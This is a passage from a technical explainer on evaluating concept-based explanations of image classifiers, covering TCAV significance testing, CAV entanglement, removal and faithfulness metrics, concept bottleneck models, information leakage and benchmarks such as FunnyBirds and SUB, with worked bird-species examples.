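| Random set B | 0.35 | 0.15 | −4.5 |

With 20 runs, any $t$ beyond about ±2.4 is significant at the corrected threshold of 0.025, so both meaningless sets count as significant. A safer test compares the concept's average with the averages of many random positive sets. If the averages of 20 such sets have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.13, the striped-belly score is $0.30/(0.13\sqrt{1 + 1/20}) = 2.3$ standard errors from that mean. The p-value is then about 0.04, which is much weaker evidence than $t = 13.4$ and is not significant at the corrected threshold.

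More runs help the original test distinguish an effect from noise, but even a small effect can still pass. With 500 runs and a standard deviation of 0.10, an average of only 0.55 has a $t$ of 11. The correction for multiple comparisons must also become stricter as more pairs are tested. Testing 112 attributes against 200 species requires 22,400 comparisons, which lowers the Bonferroni threshold to about 0.000002.

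### What a CAV may contain besides its concept

A significant TCAV score shows that the classifier's output for a class is sensitive to a direction in its activations, but that direction may not represent the concept it is named after. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, examine three causes: correlated concepts, the choice of layer and the concept's position in the image.

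A CAV is called entangled if it also separates images that contain a second concept from images that don't. Suppose the directions for "striped" and "red" are perpendicular, but the striped images used to train the "striped" CAV were often red, so the CAV is 0.8 times the striped direction plus 0.6 times the red one. If the classifier uses only red to recognize a class, the gradient for that class points along the red direction, and $S$ is positive on every photograph. "Striped" then gets a TCAV score of 1 although the classifier ignores stripes.

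Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing the cosine similarities between the CAVs of related concepts and checking whether they match the expected relationships. They applied their checks to a published use of CAVs in melanoma diagnosis and found that entanglement made the results uninterpretable. The choice of negative images also substantially changed what a CAV meant.

Kim and colleagues regard overlap between related concepts as natural, and propose relative CAVs for finer distinctions. A relative CAV for stripes uses dotted and meshed textures as negatives instead of random photographs. For striped bellies, the negatives could be plain bellies of the same colour on similar birds. This removes much of what the two sets share from the CAV, but the score then shows only whether stripes support the class prediction more than the chosen alternatives do.

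The layer matters because a CAV in one layer generally has no exact counterpart in a later one. Nicolson and colleagues call two CAVs consistent if adding the first in the earlier layer always has the same effect as adding the second in the later layer. If $f$ is the part of the network between the layers, this requires

$$f(a_1 + v_1) = a_2 + v_2$$

for every image. Most networks violate this because they contain nonlinear steps. ReLU, for example, turns negative numbers into zero. Adding 1 to an activation of 1 raises the output by 1, but adding 1 to an activation of −2 leaves the output at zero, so no single $v_2$ fits both images. Different TCAV scores in different layers are therefore not necessarily errors. Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers, and an evaluator should report them all instead of selecting the one with the highest score.

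A CAV can depend on a concept's position because Kim and colleagues flatten a convolutional layer's activations into one long vector, which gives every location its own weights. If the striped objects in the training images are usually on the left, the CAV can represent "stripes on the left". Plotting the CAV's weights by location reveals this. Nicolson and colleagues also train separate CAVs for stripes on the left and on the right to test whether the classifier's score for a class is equally sensitive to both.

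A TCAV score is hard to interpret if the CAV detects its concept poorly. Nicolson and colleagues say that the classifiers used to create CAVs are typically 80–95% accurate. Sorting other photographs by their similarity to the CAV can also reveal unexpected associations. When Kim and colleagues sorted striped images using a CAV for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes.

#### Classifier weights and pattern-based CAVs

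Even without entanglement, the vector that best detects a concept can differ from the direction in which the concept moves the activations, because a linear classifier's weights also cancel out distracting signals. Pahde and colleagues call this difference directional divergence.

Suppose a layer has two activations, $a_1 = c + d$ and $a_2 = d$, where $c$ is the amount of striped belly in a photograph and $d$ is the photograph's brightness. The best detector of $c$ is $a_1 - a_2$, so the detector's weights point along $(1, -1)$. But adding stripes changes only $a_1$, so the concept's true direction is $(1, 0)$.

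Now suppose the species logit is $a_1 + 2a_2$, with gradient $(1, 2)$. Adding stripes raises the logit at a rate of 1. But TCAV with the classifier's weights gives a directional derivative of $(1 - 2)/\sqrt{2} = -0.71$ for every photograph, and therefore a score of 0, which wrongly indicates that stripes lower the logit.

Pattern-based CAVs, the remedy that Pahde and colleagues propose, measure how the activations vary with the concept label $t$:

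$$p = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(t_i - \bar t)}{\sum_i (t_i - \bar t)^2}.$$

With yes-or-no labels, this equals the average activation for images with the concept minus the average for images without it. In the example, it gives $(1, 0)$ if brightness is unrelated to stripes. Elisha and colleagues also build their concept vectors from a difference of averages, and cite earlier evidence that this method is more robust to perturbations than training a classifier.

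The pattern changes if photographs with striped bellies are also brighter by 0.5 on average. The difference of averages becomes $(1.5, 0.5)$, which mixes brightness into the concept, while the classifier's weights stay at $(1, -1)$. An evaluator should therefore use classifier weights to detect a concept, and a pattern computed from negatives that match the positives in everything but the concept to measure the effect of changing it. The choice between weights and pattern matters just as much when someone removes a direction to repair a model.

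### Removing and keeping concepts

TCAV can also miss a concept that the classifier depends on, because it measures only how the logit responds to tiny changes. Suppose the species logit rises with the amount of striping up to a limit and then stays flat. The derivative is zero on clearly striped birds, although removing the stripes would greatly lower the logit. Removal tests measure this larger change.

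Let $s(x)$ be the probability of the predicted class, and let $R$ be the concepts that an explanation names as important. Write $x^{\setminus R}$ for the input without those concepts and $x^{R}$ for the input with only those concepts. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give the two standard scores, which researchers first used for explanations of text classifiers:

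$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R}).$$

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because removing important concepts should worsen the prediction, and low sufficiency, because keeping only those concepts should preserve it. Some papers report the remaining accuracy instead of the drop in accuracy, in which case low comprehensiveness and high sufficiency are better.

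Deletion and insertion curves repeat the measurement one concept at a time. In this example, the explanation ranks striped belly first, red crown second and long bill third:

| Concepts deleted or inserted | Probability after deletion | Probability after insertion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Striped belly | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Striped belly, red crown | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| All three | 0.05 | 0.90 |

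For "striped belly" alone, comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. With the points joined by straight lines, the area under the curve divided by the three steps is 0.34 for deletion and 0.59 for insertion. With a good ranking, the deletion curve falls early and the insertion curve rises early.

Elisha and colleagues ran the concept version on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For ResNet-50, their method had an insertion area of 51.2% and a deletion area of 8.7%. Three older concept-discovery methods ranged from 43.7% to 48.2% on insertion and from 9.6% to 11.3% on deletion. The methods differ in both the concepts they find and how they rank them, so these figures don't isolate the effect of ranking. Deleting each method's own concepts in random order would show how much the ranking contributes.

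#### Completeness

The scores above concern one prediction at a time. In 2020, Yeh and colleagues proposed a completeness score for a whole set of concepts. They reduce each image to its concept scores, train a small network to map those scores back into the layer's activation space, and pass the result through the rest of the classifier. If $A_f$ is the original accuracy, $A_c$ is the best accuracy from concept scores alone and $A_r$ is the accuracy of random guessing, then

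$$\text{completeness} = \frac{A_c - A_r}{A_f - A_r}.$$

With 200 species, guessing is right 0.5% of the time. If the classifier is 80% accurate and predictions from the concept scores are 60% accurate, completeness is (60 − 0.5)/(80 − 0.5) ≈ 0.75.

A high value means that the concepts carry enough information to reproduce the predictions, but not necessarily that the original classifier uses them, since the added network can use any information in the scores. Random directions can also carry enough information, so an evaluator needs to compute completeness for an equal number of them.

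#### A baseline of random removals

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan et al., 2026) includes this kind of control in its removal tests. The paper's model, MM-CBM, is based on CLIP and scores concepts for both the image and the name of each class. It multiplies the two scores for each concept and adds up the five largest products, so each concept's contribution to the prediction is known exactly.

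Shi and colleagues either kept or removed the concepts with the largest contributions, then did the same with random concepts. They drew the random ones only from concepts that had contributed positively. On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, where the model's normal accuracy is 81.7%, they obtained these accuracies:

| Number of concepts | Keep top | Keep random | Remove top | Remove random |
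|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.4% | 18.3% | 59.9% | 74.5% |
| 2 | 70.7% | 36.2% | 31.6% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 79.2% | 54.9% | 12.9% | 47.8% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 76.4% | 3.9% | 22.1% |

Removing the top three concepts lowers accuracy by 69 points, but removing three random ones lowers it by 34. Without this random baseline, the top concepts would seem about twice as important. Removing random concepts has such a large effect because each prediction depends on only about ten concepts. If there are exactly ten, three random picks include at least one of the top three 71% of the time.

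Keeping five concepts tests very little. The model adds up only five products, so keeping the top five leaves the winning class's total unchanged, and the other classes' totals cannot rise. This design almost guarantees near-perfect accuracy, and keeping five random concepts comes within about 5 points of it. On CUB, the gap is 1.4 points (76.46% against 75.04%).

The results for one to three concepts are good evidence that MM-CBM's stated contributions identify what drives its predictions. This is easier to achieve in MM-CBM than in an ordinary network, where the contributions can't be read off a sum. The results do not show whether a concept score measures the concept it is named after.

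### Why masking pixels can mislead

To test an ordinary classifier, evaluators often remove a concept by covering it in the photograph. A black patch on a bird's belly removes the stripes, but it also adds a sharp-edged black shape that the network never saw in training. The drop in probability then reflects both the missing stripes and the network's reaction to the patch. Elisha and colleagues write that filling regions with black or another colour creates artefacts at the edges, and that pixel perturbations shift images away from the training data.

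The patch can also fail to remove the concept. A black patch in the exact outline of a long bill still shows the bill's shape, so the network may keep recognising it. The test then underestimates how much the network relies on the bill.

As a control, an equally large area elsewhere in the image can be covered. For example, covering the belly might lower the predicted probability from 0.90 to 0.40, while covering a background area of the same shape lowers it to 0.70. Up to 0.20 of the 0.50 drop may then come from the patch itself rather than from hiding the belly. Repeating the test with blurred or average-coloured patches shows whether the conclusion depends on how the patch is filled.

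When building their concept vectors, Elisha and colleagues avoid some artefacts by passing the mask through the convolutional network together with the image, so that each layer keeps only activations that come from uncovered pixels. However, their saliency maps weight each concept by how much the class probability falls when the concept's region is set to zero. This gives their method an advantage on deletion tests, which score methods on how well they find regions whose masking lowers the prediction.

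A procedure called ROAR retrains the classifier on masked images so that masked images resemble its training data. But retraining produces a different classifier, which may learn to rely on whatever evidence remains in the masked images.

### Tests with known answers

FunnyBirds, which Hesse and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses computer-generated birds. Each bird has a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail, and the renderer can draw the same bird with any one of them removed. Because no patch covers the missing part, the change in the classifier's output is a much cleaner measure of that part's importance.

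Elisha and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on the benchmark's 500 test images of 50 bird classes. They supplied their method with the five parts as its concepts and compared it with saliency maps, which score the importance of individual pixels. In this benchmark, completeness means that an explanation covers all the important parts, correctness that it covers only important ones, and contrastivity that it distinguishes between classes. These are the results for all six methods:

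| Method | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Score-CAM | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| IIA | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| AblationCAM | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| ConEx | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.92 |

ConEx leads on all three scores, so its good deletion results do not depend entirely on masks. Its margins over the next-best method are small, at 0.02 to 0.04, and come from a single network. Correctness is the weakest score for every method. The comparison includes no random ranking of the five parts, so it is unclear how far 0.64 is above chance. The test also does not measure how well ConEx discovers concepts, because the parts are supplied in advance.

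Nicolson and colleagues built a simpler known-answer dataset, Elements, to study CAVs. Each image contains several objects, and the experimenter controls their colour, brightness, size, shape, texture and position, as well as which combinations define a class. The experimenter can therefore train a network with deliberately correlated concepts and see whether TCAV separates them. Nicolson and colleagues point out that an earlier benchmark, which pastes objects into real scenes, makes it hard to know how similar two concepts are or how each relates to the class.

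A network does not always learn the rules that define a dataset's classes. If a beak and a tail each identify a species, the network may use only the beak. Removing parts from the trained classifier's input shows which ones it relies on, which can't be determined from the class definition alone.

### Why faithfulness criteria disagree

Removing one part at a time can also miss a feature the classifier uses, because another feature may be enough for the same prediction. Suppose a classifier recognises a species with full confidence from either its striped belly or its red crown. Removing the stripes changes nothing, so comprehensiveness is 0, its worst score. Keeping only the stripes preserves the prediction, so sufficiency is also 0, its best score. If the classifier instead needs both features, the prediction fails whether the stripes are removed or are the only part kept, so comprehensiveness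 is perfect and sufficiency is the worst possible. Both scores are correct in each case, because comprehensiveness measures whether the stripes are necessary and sufficiency measures whether they are enough.

Shanklin and colleagues analysed eight faithfulness criteria and sorted them into three groups:

| What should be true of a good explanation | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Its importance values predict or track changes in the model's score | Infidelity, faithfulness correlation |
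| Disturbing the features it names changes the score | Comprehensiveness, area over the perturbation curve, prediction gap for important features |
| The features it names support a high score, or disturbing the others changes little | Sufficiency, insertion area, prediction gap for unimportant features |

Their analysis concerns input features, but the same formulas apply when concepts take the place of features. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change that an explanation predicts and the change that occurs. For $m$ concepts with claimed importances $\phi_j$, removed one at a time, it is

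$$\text{infidelity} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big(\phi_j - \big[s(x) - s(x^{\setminus j})\big]\Big)^2.$$

Shanklin and colleagues constructed a model with four features and a score of 20 when all are present. Removing them singly lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compared three explanations, using each one's two highest-ranked features for sufficiency and comprehensiveness:

| Claimed importances | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
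|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does better on one criterion. The first exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, but its top two features alone produce a score of only 1. Feature 1 matters mainly in combination with features 3 and 4, which removing one feature at a time cannot show.

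Shanklin and colleagues conclude that such disagreements are usually not measurement errors. An explanation is faithful if its claim about the model is accurate, but a list of important features could be claiming that the features are necessary, that they are sufficient, or that their values predict the size of a change. Which claim to test depends on how the explanation will be used. Someone who wants to know what would happen without a concept needs comprehensiveness, while someone checking whether a short explanation is enough on its own needs sufficiency.

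The constructed example proves that the criteria can conflict, but it doesn't show how often they do in real classifiers. Some disagreement also comes from faulty measurement, such as the effect of a black patch. Shanklin and colleagues accept that a choice like how to replace a removed feature can fall into either category. An evaluator should report both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, using the same replacement method and random baseline for each.

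### Differences between concepts

An average over concepts can also hide large differences. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) compared two systems that report lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc in photographs of the retina. One uses MedSAM, a medical segmentation model, and the other uses a vision-language model. The study used 40 images, ten from each of four datasets. The researchers divided each image into about seven regions and blacked out 50 combinations of them. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between how much of a concept's evidence they covered and how much the system's response for that concept changed.

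Averaging their results over the four datasets gives these correlations:

| Concept | MedSAM | Vision-language model |
|---|---|---|
| Lesions | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Blood vessels | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| Optic disc | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Average | 0.43 | 0.39 |

The overall averages are close, but the vision-language model is much better for vessels and MedSAM is better for the other two concepts. The vision-language model's vessel result was statistically significant in all four datasets. For MedSAM, only three of the twelve combinations of concept and dataset were significant, so its apparent strengths are less certain.

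The vessel result may be due to the total area blacked out rather than the missing vessels. Vessels run through much of the retina, so covering more of them usually blacks out more of the image. Comparing masks that cover the same total area but different amounts of vessel would separate these effects.

The study tests whether a concept response depends on the right part of the image. Someone auditing a diagnostic classifier would need to run this test for each concept and also test whether the diagnosis depends on the response, which the study does not do.

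## Testing whether a concept bottleneck means what it says

Class accuracy, the figure that papers on concept bottleneck models (CBMs) report most often, can't show whether a "striped belly" score measures striped bellies.

### Random concepts can classify well

Post-hoc CBMs, which build on a frozen network, can stay accurate even when random directions replace their learned concepts, and Schmalwasser and colleagues explain why. Each "concept score" is then a meaningless weighted sum of activations. With enough of these scores, however, a newly trained final layer can work back to the original activations and classify just as the network did. In the linear case, the argument has four steps:

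1. A layer has $d$ activations, but they vary in only $m$ independent ways. Each activation vector is then $a = Uz$, where $U$ is a fixed matrix and $z$ has $m$ entries.
2. The $K$ random directions form a matrix $P$, so the concept scores are $c = Pa = PUz$.
3. If $K$ is at least $m$, the random matrix $PU$ loses no information (with probability 1), and its pseudoinverse recovers $z = (PU)^{\dagger}c$.
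4. The original activations are therefore $a = U(PU)^{\dagger}c$. If the network's own final layer has weights $W$, a new final layer with weights $WU(PU)^{\dagger}$ gives identical predictions.

For example, suppose a layer has three activations and the third is always zero. Two random directions, (1, 2, 5) and (3, −1, 4), are labelled "striped belly" and "red crown". Their scores are $c_1 = a_1 + 2a_2$ and $c_2 = 3a_1 - a_2$. If the network's logit for a species is $2a_1 - a_2$, the new final layer reproduces it exactly as $(5c_2 - c_1)/7$. Neither score has anything to do with its name, yet the formula looks like an explanation in which a red crown counts strongly for the species and a striped belly slightly against it.

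Real activations don't fit such a subspace exactly, so Schmalwasser and colleagues also tested the idea on CUB, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Elements, the synthetic dataset of shapes from the previous section. As they added random directions, accuracy on all four datasets approached that of the network without a bottleneck. Post-hoc CBMs with real concepts did only marginally better than those with the same number of random directions.

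Class accuracy therefore needs the same baseline as the completeness score, namely the result from an equal number of random directions. Even if the concepts clearly beat this baseline, that shows only that they carry more information about the class than random directions do, and their names could still be wrong.

### Where post-hoc concepts go wrong

Random concepts succeed because the final layer can adapt to them. Schmalwasser and colleagues removed this freedom on Elements by using a fixed final layer that applies the correct rule from true concepts to the 36 classes. They compared it with a trained final layer for concepts learned from different images and labels:

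| Images and labels used to learn the concepts | Concept accuracy on the task | Class accuracy, trained final layer | Class accuracy, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, true labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects, all showing the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one showing the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Unrelated patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task images, 25% random label noise | 98% | 100% | 98% |
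| Task images, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task images, labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained final layer hides every failure, and concept accuracy can hide them too. With labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector that takes text prompts, 85% of the concept predictions were correct, but the fixed rule did barely better than guessing (2.8%). Most concepts are absent from any one object, so a model can probably reach 85% while missing many that are present.

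The fixed rule requires knowing how concepts determine classes, which is rarely possible with photographs. Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore propose two measures for identifying the causes of bad concepts.

#### A gap between two sets of images

Post-hoc CBMs often learn concepts from a separate collection, such as Broden. A direction that detects stripes on fabric may fail on birds. To estimate this risk, the evaluator trains a classifier to tell the two sets apart from their activations. If its error rate on held-out images is $\epsilon$, the estimated divergence is

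$$\hat d = 2(1-2\epsilon).$$

The divergence $\hat d$ is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it never makes a mistake. Half of $\hat d$ is added to the error on the original images and two terms that Schmalwasser and colleagues treat as constant or negligible, which gives an upper bound on the concept error for the task images. If the classifier's error rate is 5%, the divergence is 1.8 and adds 0.9 to the bound. Since the concept error can't exceed 1, the bound then rules out almost nothing, so the divergence is more useful for ranking candidate collections.

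The measure ranked them well on Elements, where its correlation with the actual increase in concept error was above 0.9. On CUB and Broden the correlation was above 0.85, but two datasets provide only four pairings, including each dataset with itself. The measure's main advantage is that it needs no concept labels for the task images, but the classifier may separate the sets by something irrelevant to the concept, such as image sharpness.

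#### Systematic errors in automatic labels

Other post-hoc CBMs learn from concept labels that a vision-language model generates for the task images. Random mistakes in these labels largely cancel out during training, which is why 25% noise did so little harm in the table. Systematic mistakes don't, so if the vision-language model labels every image with water as containing a boat, the CBM learns to detect water for its "boat" concept.

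For each concept, Schmalwasser and colleagues subtract the true label from the automatic one. They report the average size of this error and its absolute correlation with each of the network's activations. Concepts are at risk when both are large. On Elements and the first 50 concepts of CUB, errors from CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO all correlated significantly with activations, but errors from randomly flipped labels did not. Some apparent errors on CUB may be mistakes in the dataset's own annotations. They used CIFAR only in the random-direction test.

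The correlation alone is a poor way to choose a labelling model. Schmalwasser and colleagues conclude that Grounding DINO is preferable by this criterion because its correlation, averaged over the Elements concepts, was the lowest (0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3). But with the fixed rule, Grounding DINO's concepts reached only 4%, while CLIP's reached 54% and DINOv3's 78%. Correlation ignores the size of the errors, whereas the condition Schmalwasser and colleagues derive depends on the average product of error and activation, which combines size and correlation. Reporting that product would follow their theory more closely.

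### Whether important concepts are present and in the right place

An evaluator who has concept labels for the test images can check the explanations directly. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett, 2025) defines three metrics for this and applies them to a post-hoc CBM on CUB. Let $\hat u_j$ be an image's score for concept $j$, and $\theta_{jk}$ the weight that connects the concept to species $k$.

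The global importance metric uses cosine similarity to compare a concept's weights for all 200 species with the annotators' values for the same species. Many concepts scored near zero or below, and "black eye colour" scored −0.63. These scores are less damning than they look, because adding the same number to a concept's weight for every species changes the cosine but shifts all the logits equally, leaving the predictions unchanged. For example, if a concept is present in the first three of four species, the weights (2, 2, 2, 0) score 1 and the equivalent weights (−1, −1, −1, −3) score −0.5. Pearson correlation would be the better choice, since it is 1 in both cases.

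The existence metric ranks the concepts behind one prediction and records the share of the top $l$ that are present in the image:

$$\text{CEM}_l = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{s=1}^{l}\mathbf{1}[\text{the concept ranked } s \text{ is present}].$$

The location metric projects the network's feature maps onto the concept direction to make a heatmap. It then checks whether the most active region contains the annotated centre of the right body part, such as the beak for "hooked beak". With a region covering one-twelfth of the image, Aysel and colleagues obtained these results:

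| Concepts ranked by | Top concept present | Top five present | Top concept in the right place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, $\theta_{jk}$ | 39.2% | 37.1% | 10.8% |
| Score, $\hat u_j$ | 84.3% | 77.2% | 14.9% |
| Weight × score, $\theta_{jk}\hat u_j$ | 49.3% | 41.2% | 13.3% |

When concepts were ranked by weight alone, under 40% of the top-ranked ones were present. Aysel and colleagues prefer to rank by the product, because it measures what a concept contributes to the prediction. By that ranking, the top concept was present about half the time. In one example, the most important concept for an American Redstart was "white throat", although the bird's throat is black.

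However, an explanation can correctly include a concept that is absent from the image. If the score and the weight are both negative, their product is positive, and the model treats the lack of a white throat as evidence for the species. The existence metric counts this as a failure. Separating concepts with positive scores from those with negative scores would show how often this happens.

The location results are weak under every ranking. A randomly placed region of that size would contain the annotated point about 8% of the time. When Aysel and colleagues enlarged the region to half the image, the success rate for the product ranking rose to only 59%, compared with 50% by chance.

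### Information leakage

A concept score can be correct and still carry extra information. Suppose there are four species, and only the first two have striped bellies. A CBM gives them "striped belly" scores of 0.95, 0.85, 0.15 and 0.05. With a cut-off of 0.5, every concept prediction is right. But each species has a different score, so the final layer can use the exact score to identify the species. Researchers call this information leakage.

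Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure it by comparing predicted and true concepts. If $y$ is the class, $c_i$ the true concept, $\hat c_i$ its predicted score, $I$ mutual information and $H$ entropy, the concepts-task leakage of concept $i$ is

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

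In the example, identifying the species takes 2 bits. The true concept supplies 1 bit and the score supplies both, so CTL is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. A second measure, interconcept leakage (ICL), does the same for pairs of concepts. With $N(u,v) = I(u;v)/\sqrt{H(u)H(v)}$ as the mutual information of two variables, scaled by their entropies, it is

$$\text{ICL}_{ij} = \max\big(0,\ N(\hat c_i, \hat c_j) - N(c_i, c_j)\big).$$

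Leakage depends on how the model is trained. In independent training, the concept predictor and the final layer each learn from true concept labels. In joint training, they learn together, so the predictor can adjust its scores to improve the final layer's predictions. Parisini and colleagues found more leakage when joint training gave concept accuracy little weight. "Hard" CBMs avoid leakage by rounding each concept to 0 or 1 before the final layer. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as an ad hoc bottleneck. Both measures were close to zero for hard CBMs, as they should be.

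There are simpler alternatives. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) trains one linear classifier on predicted concepts and another on true ones, and treats any advantage of the first as leakage. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues propose another information-based measure in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025). However, they tested it mainly on synthetic data and found that its stability depended on the classifier used for the estimate.

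A low leakage score doesn't prove that a model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a leakage score (CTL) of 0.052 for an ordinary CBM and 0.002 for an energy-based CBM. The second model scores near zero because it bypasses its concepts and predicts the class from the image. Low leakage also doesn't prove that the concepts are correct. On Elements, Schmalwasser and colleagues found that one leakage measure was highest (0.56) for the concepts without errors and lowest (0.41) for those learned from unrelated patterns.

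### Replacing predicted concepts with true ones

In test-time intervention, the evaluator replaces a concept bottleneck model's predicted concepts with the true ones, a few at a time, and plots class accuracy against the number replaced. The order of replacement affects the shape of the curve, so evaluators should report whether it was random.

If accuracy falls after intervention, the final layer was relying on something other than the true concept values. In the four-species example, intervention changes scores of 0.95 and 0.85 to 1, and scores of 0.15 and 0.05 to 0. The final layer can no longer distinguish the two species in each pair, so accuracy falls from 100% to 50% even though the concept values are now correct.

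Parisini and colleagues summarise the damage as

$$S_{\text{int}} = A_{\text{ref}} - A_{\text{true}},$$

where $A_{\text{true}}$ is the accuracy of the model's own final layer when it receives only true concepts, and $A_{\text{ref}}$ is that of a final layer trained on true concepts. In one pair of models for synthetic shapes, both had perfect concept and class accuracy, but $S_{\text{int}}$ was 0 for one and 0.67 for the other. Across models trained on CUB, CTL correlated with $S_{\text{int}}$ at 0.72 and ICL at 0.67. For photographs of skin lesions, the correlations were only 0.49 and 0.41.

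#### What a rising curve leaves open

Parisini and colleagues treat a falling curve as proof of leakage in a CBM, but they don't treat a rising one as proof that there is none. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives an example of a rising curve from an ordinary network trained on CUB. During training, Espinosa Zarlenga overwrote 22 neurons in the network's second-to-last layer with true concept values and rewarded it for predicting the correct class, never for predicting concepts. Its accuracy rose under intervention, as a CBM's does. The neurons' own activations matched the concepts with an average AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.94 for a CBM trained on the same concepts.

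A rising curve therefore shows that the final layer uses true concepts well when someone supplies them, but not that the model predicts those concepts from the right evidence or that they account for its predictions when nobody intervenes.

CUB's species-level labels make a rising curve even easier to get, because the "true" concepts together describe the species. Repeating the test with labels for each photograph would give the model less help.

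#### Whether leakage is always bad

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary because concept lists are usually incomplete. If a list omits something that distinguishes two species, a CBM without leakage cannot separate them. He calls leakage benign if it supplies the missing information and is kept separate from the part of the representation that an intervention changes.

He tested this with 22 CUB concepts. One model had 500 additional unnamed activations and a training penalty for errors made with true concepts. It classified 73.3% of the images correctly, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained CBM, and its concepts were almost as accurate. On average, 4.3 of a species' five largest weights belonged to the same concepts as in the CBM. The overlap was 4.5 between two CBMs trained with different random seeds, and 2.0 between the CBM and a version of the model without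 the penalty.

This is good evidence that leakage and useful interventions can coexist, but it is less convincing as a defence of the explanations. Espinosa Zarlenga says that no model can fully explain its predictions with an incomplete list of concepts, but a hard CBM's prediction follows entirely from its listed concepts, even when it is wrong. In his model, unnamed activations probably account for most of the 26-point gain in accuracy, and a user reading the 22 concepts can't see what those activations contributed. That may be acceptable when the main aim is to correct predictions, but probably not when auditing the reasons for a decision.

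### Birds with one attribute changed

Leakage scores and interventions can both fail to detect a CBM that identifies the species and then predicts that species' usual attributes rather than the ones in the image. SUB, the benchmark by Bader and colleagues, reveals this problem by testing the model on images of familiar birds, each with one attribute its species doesn't normally have, such as a Blue Jay with a yellow crown.

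Image generators tend to draw an ordinary Blue Jay when given such a request. Bader and colleagues therefore generate two images together from the same random noise, one of the altered Blue Jay and one of a bird with a yellow crown. At each step, they average the most similar parts of the two noise predictions, and they loosen this link as the images take shape. They drew 500 images for each combination and used a vision-language model to select the best 50. After further human checks, SUB contains 38,400 images of 33 species in 768 combinations.

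The benchmark records how often a model detects the new attribute and how often it correctly reports that the old one is gone. These are some of the results:

| Model | New attribute detected | Old attribute reported absent | Concept accuracy on CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, independent training | 40.8% | 51.6% | 96.7% |
| CBM, joint training | 34.3% | 54.0% | 96.9% |
| CBM, independent, labels per photograph | 32.8% | 73.6% | 85.3% |
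| CBM, a separate network per concept | 0.4% | 100.0% | 79.4% |
| Concept embedding model | 45.7% | 87.2% | 81.3% |
| People | 94.0% | 96.8% | 82.5% |

The concept embedding model, which represents each concept with vectors instead of a single number, found the most new attributes but missed over half. The two columns need to be read together, because a model that reports every concept as absent scores 0% in the first and 100% in the second. The CBM with separate networks scores very close to this.

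Bader and colleagues conclude that the models infer concepts from the species. The results only partly fit that explanation, because a model that relied purely on the species would miss the new attribute and still predict the old one, scoring near zero in both columns. The two CBMs with species-level labels fall somewhere in between. Some of their errors may also come from the artificial images, although Bader and colleagues used only species that a separate classifier recognised perfectly in generated pictures. Measuring concept accuracy on generated birds with no altered attribute would show how much the change in image style matters.

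The vision-language models that label concepts for many CBMs have the same difficulty. When choosing among an attribute's options, the best model picked the new attribute 46.8% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people and 9.3% by chance.

### Ratings by language-model judges

All the direct checks of concepts so far need true labels or specially made images. Many recent CBMs use their own automatically generated concept lists, for which neither exists. Karadag, Oklan and colleagues (2026), in *CBX-Bench*, instead ask five multimodal language models to rate explanations. Each judge sees the image, the correct class, the predicted class and the five concepts that contributed most, and gives a score from 1 to 9. The benchmark adds the scores and rescales them:

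$$q = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + s_3 + s_4 + s_5 - 5}{40}.$$

Scores of 7, 6, 8, 5 and 7, for example, give 28/40 = 0.70.

To validate the judges, Karadag and colleagues showed people pairs of explanations for the same image and asked which was more useful. Three people answered each of 900 questions, and all three agreed on only 31% of them. When most people preferred one explanation, the judges' combined scores matched that preference 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement was 83.3% when people were unanimous and 56.9% (35% by chance) when the comparison included ties.

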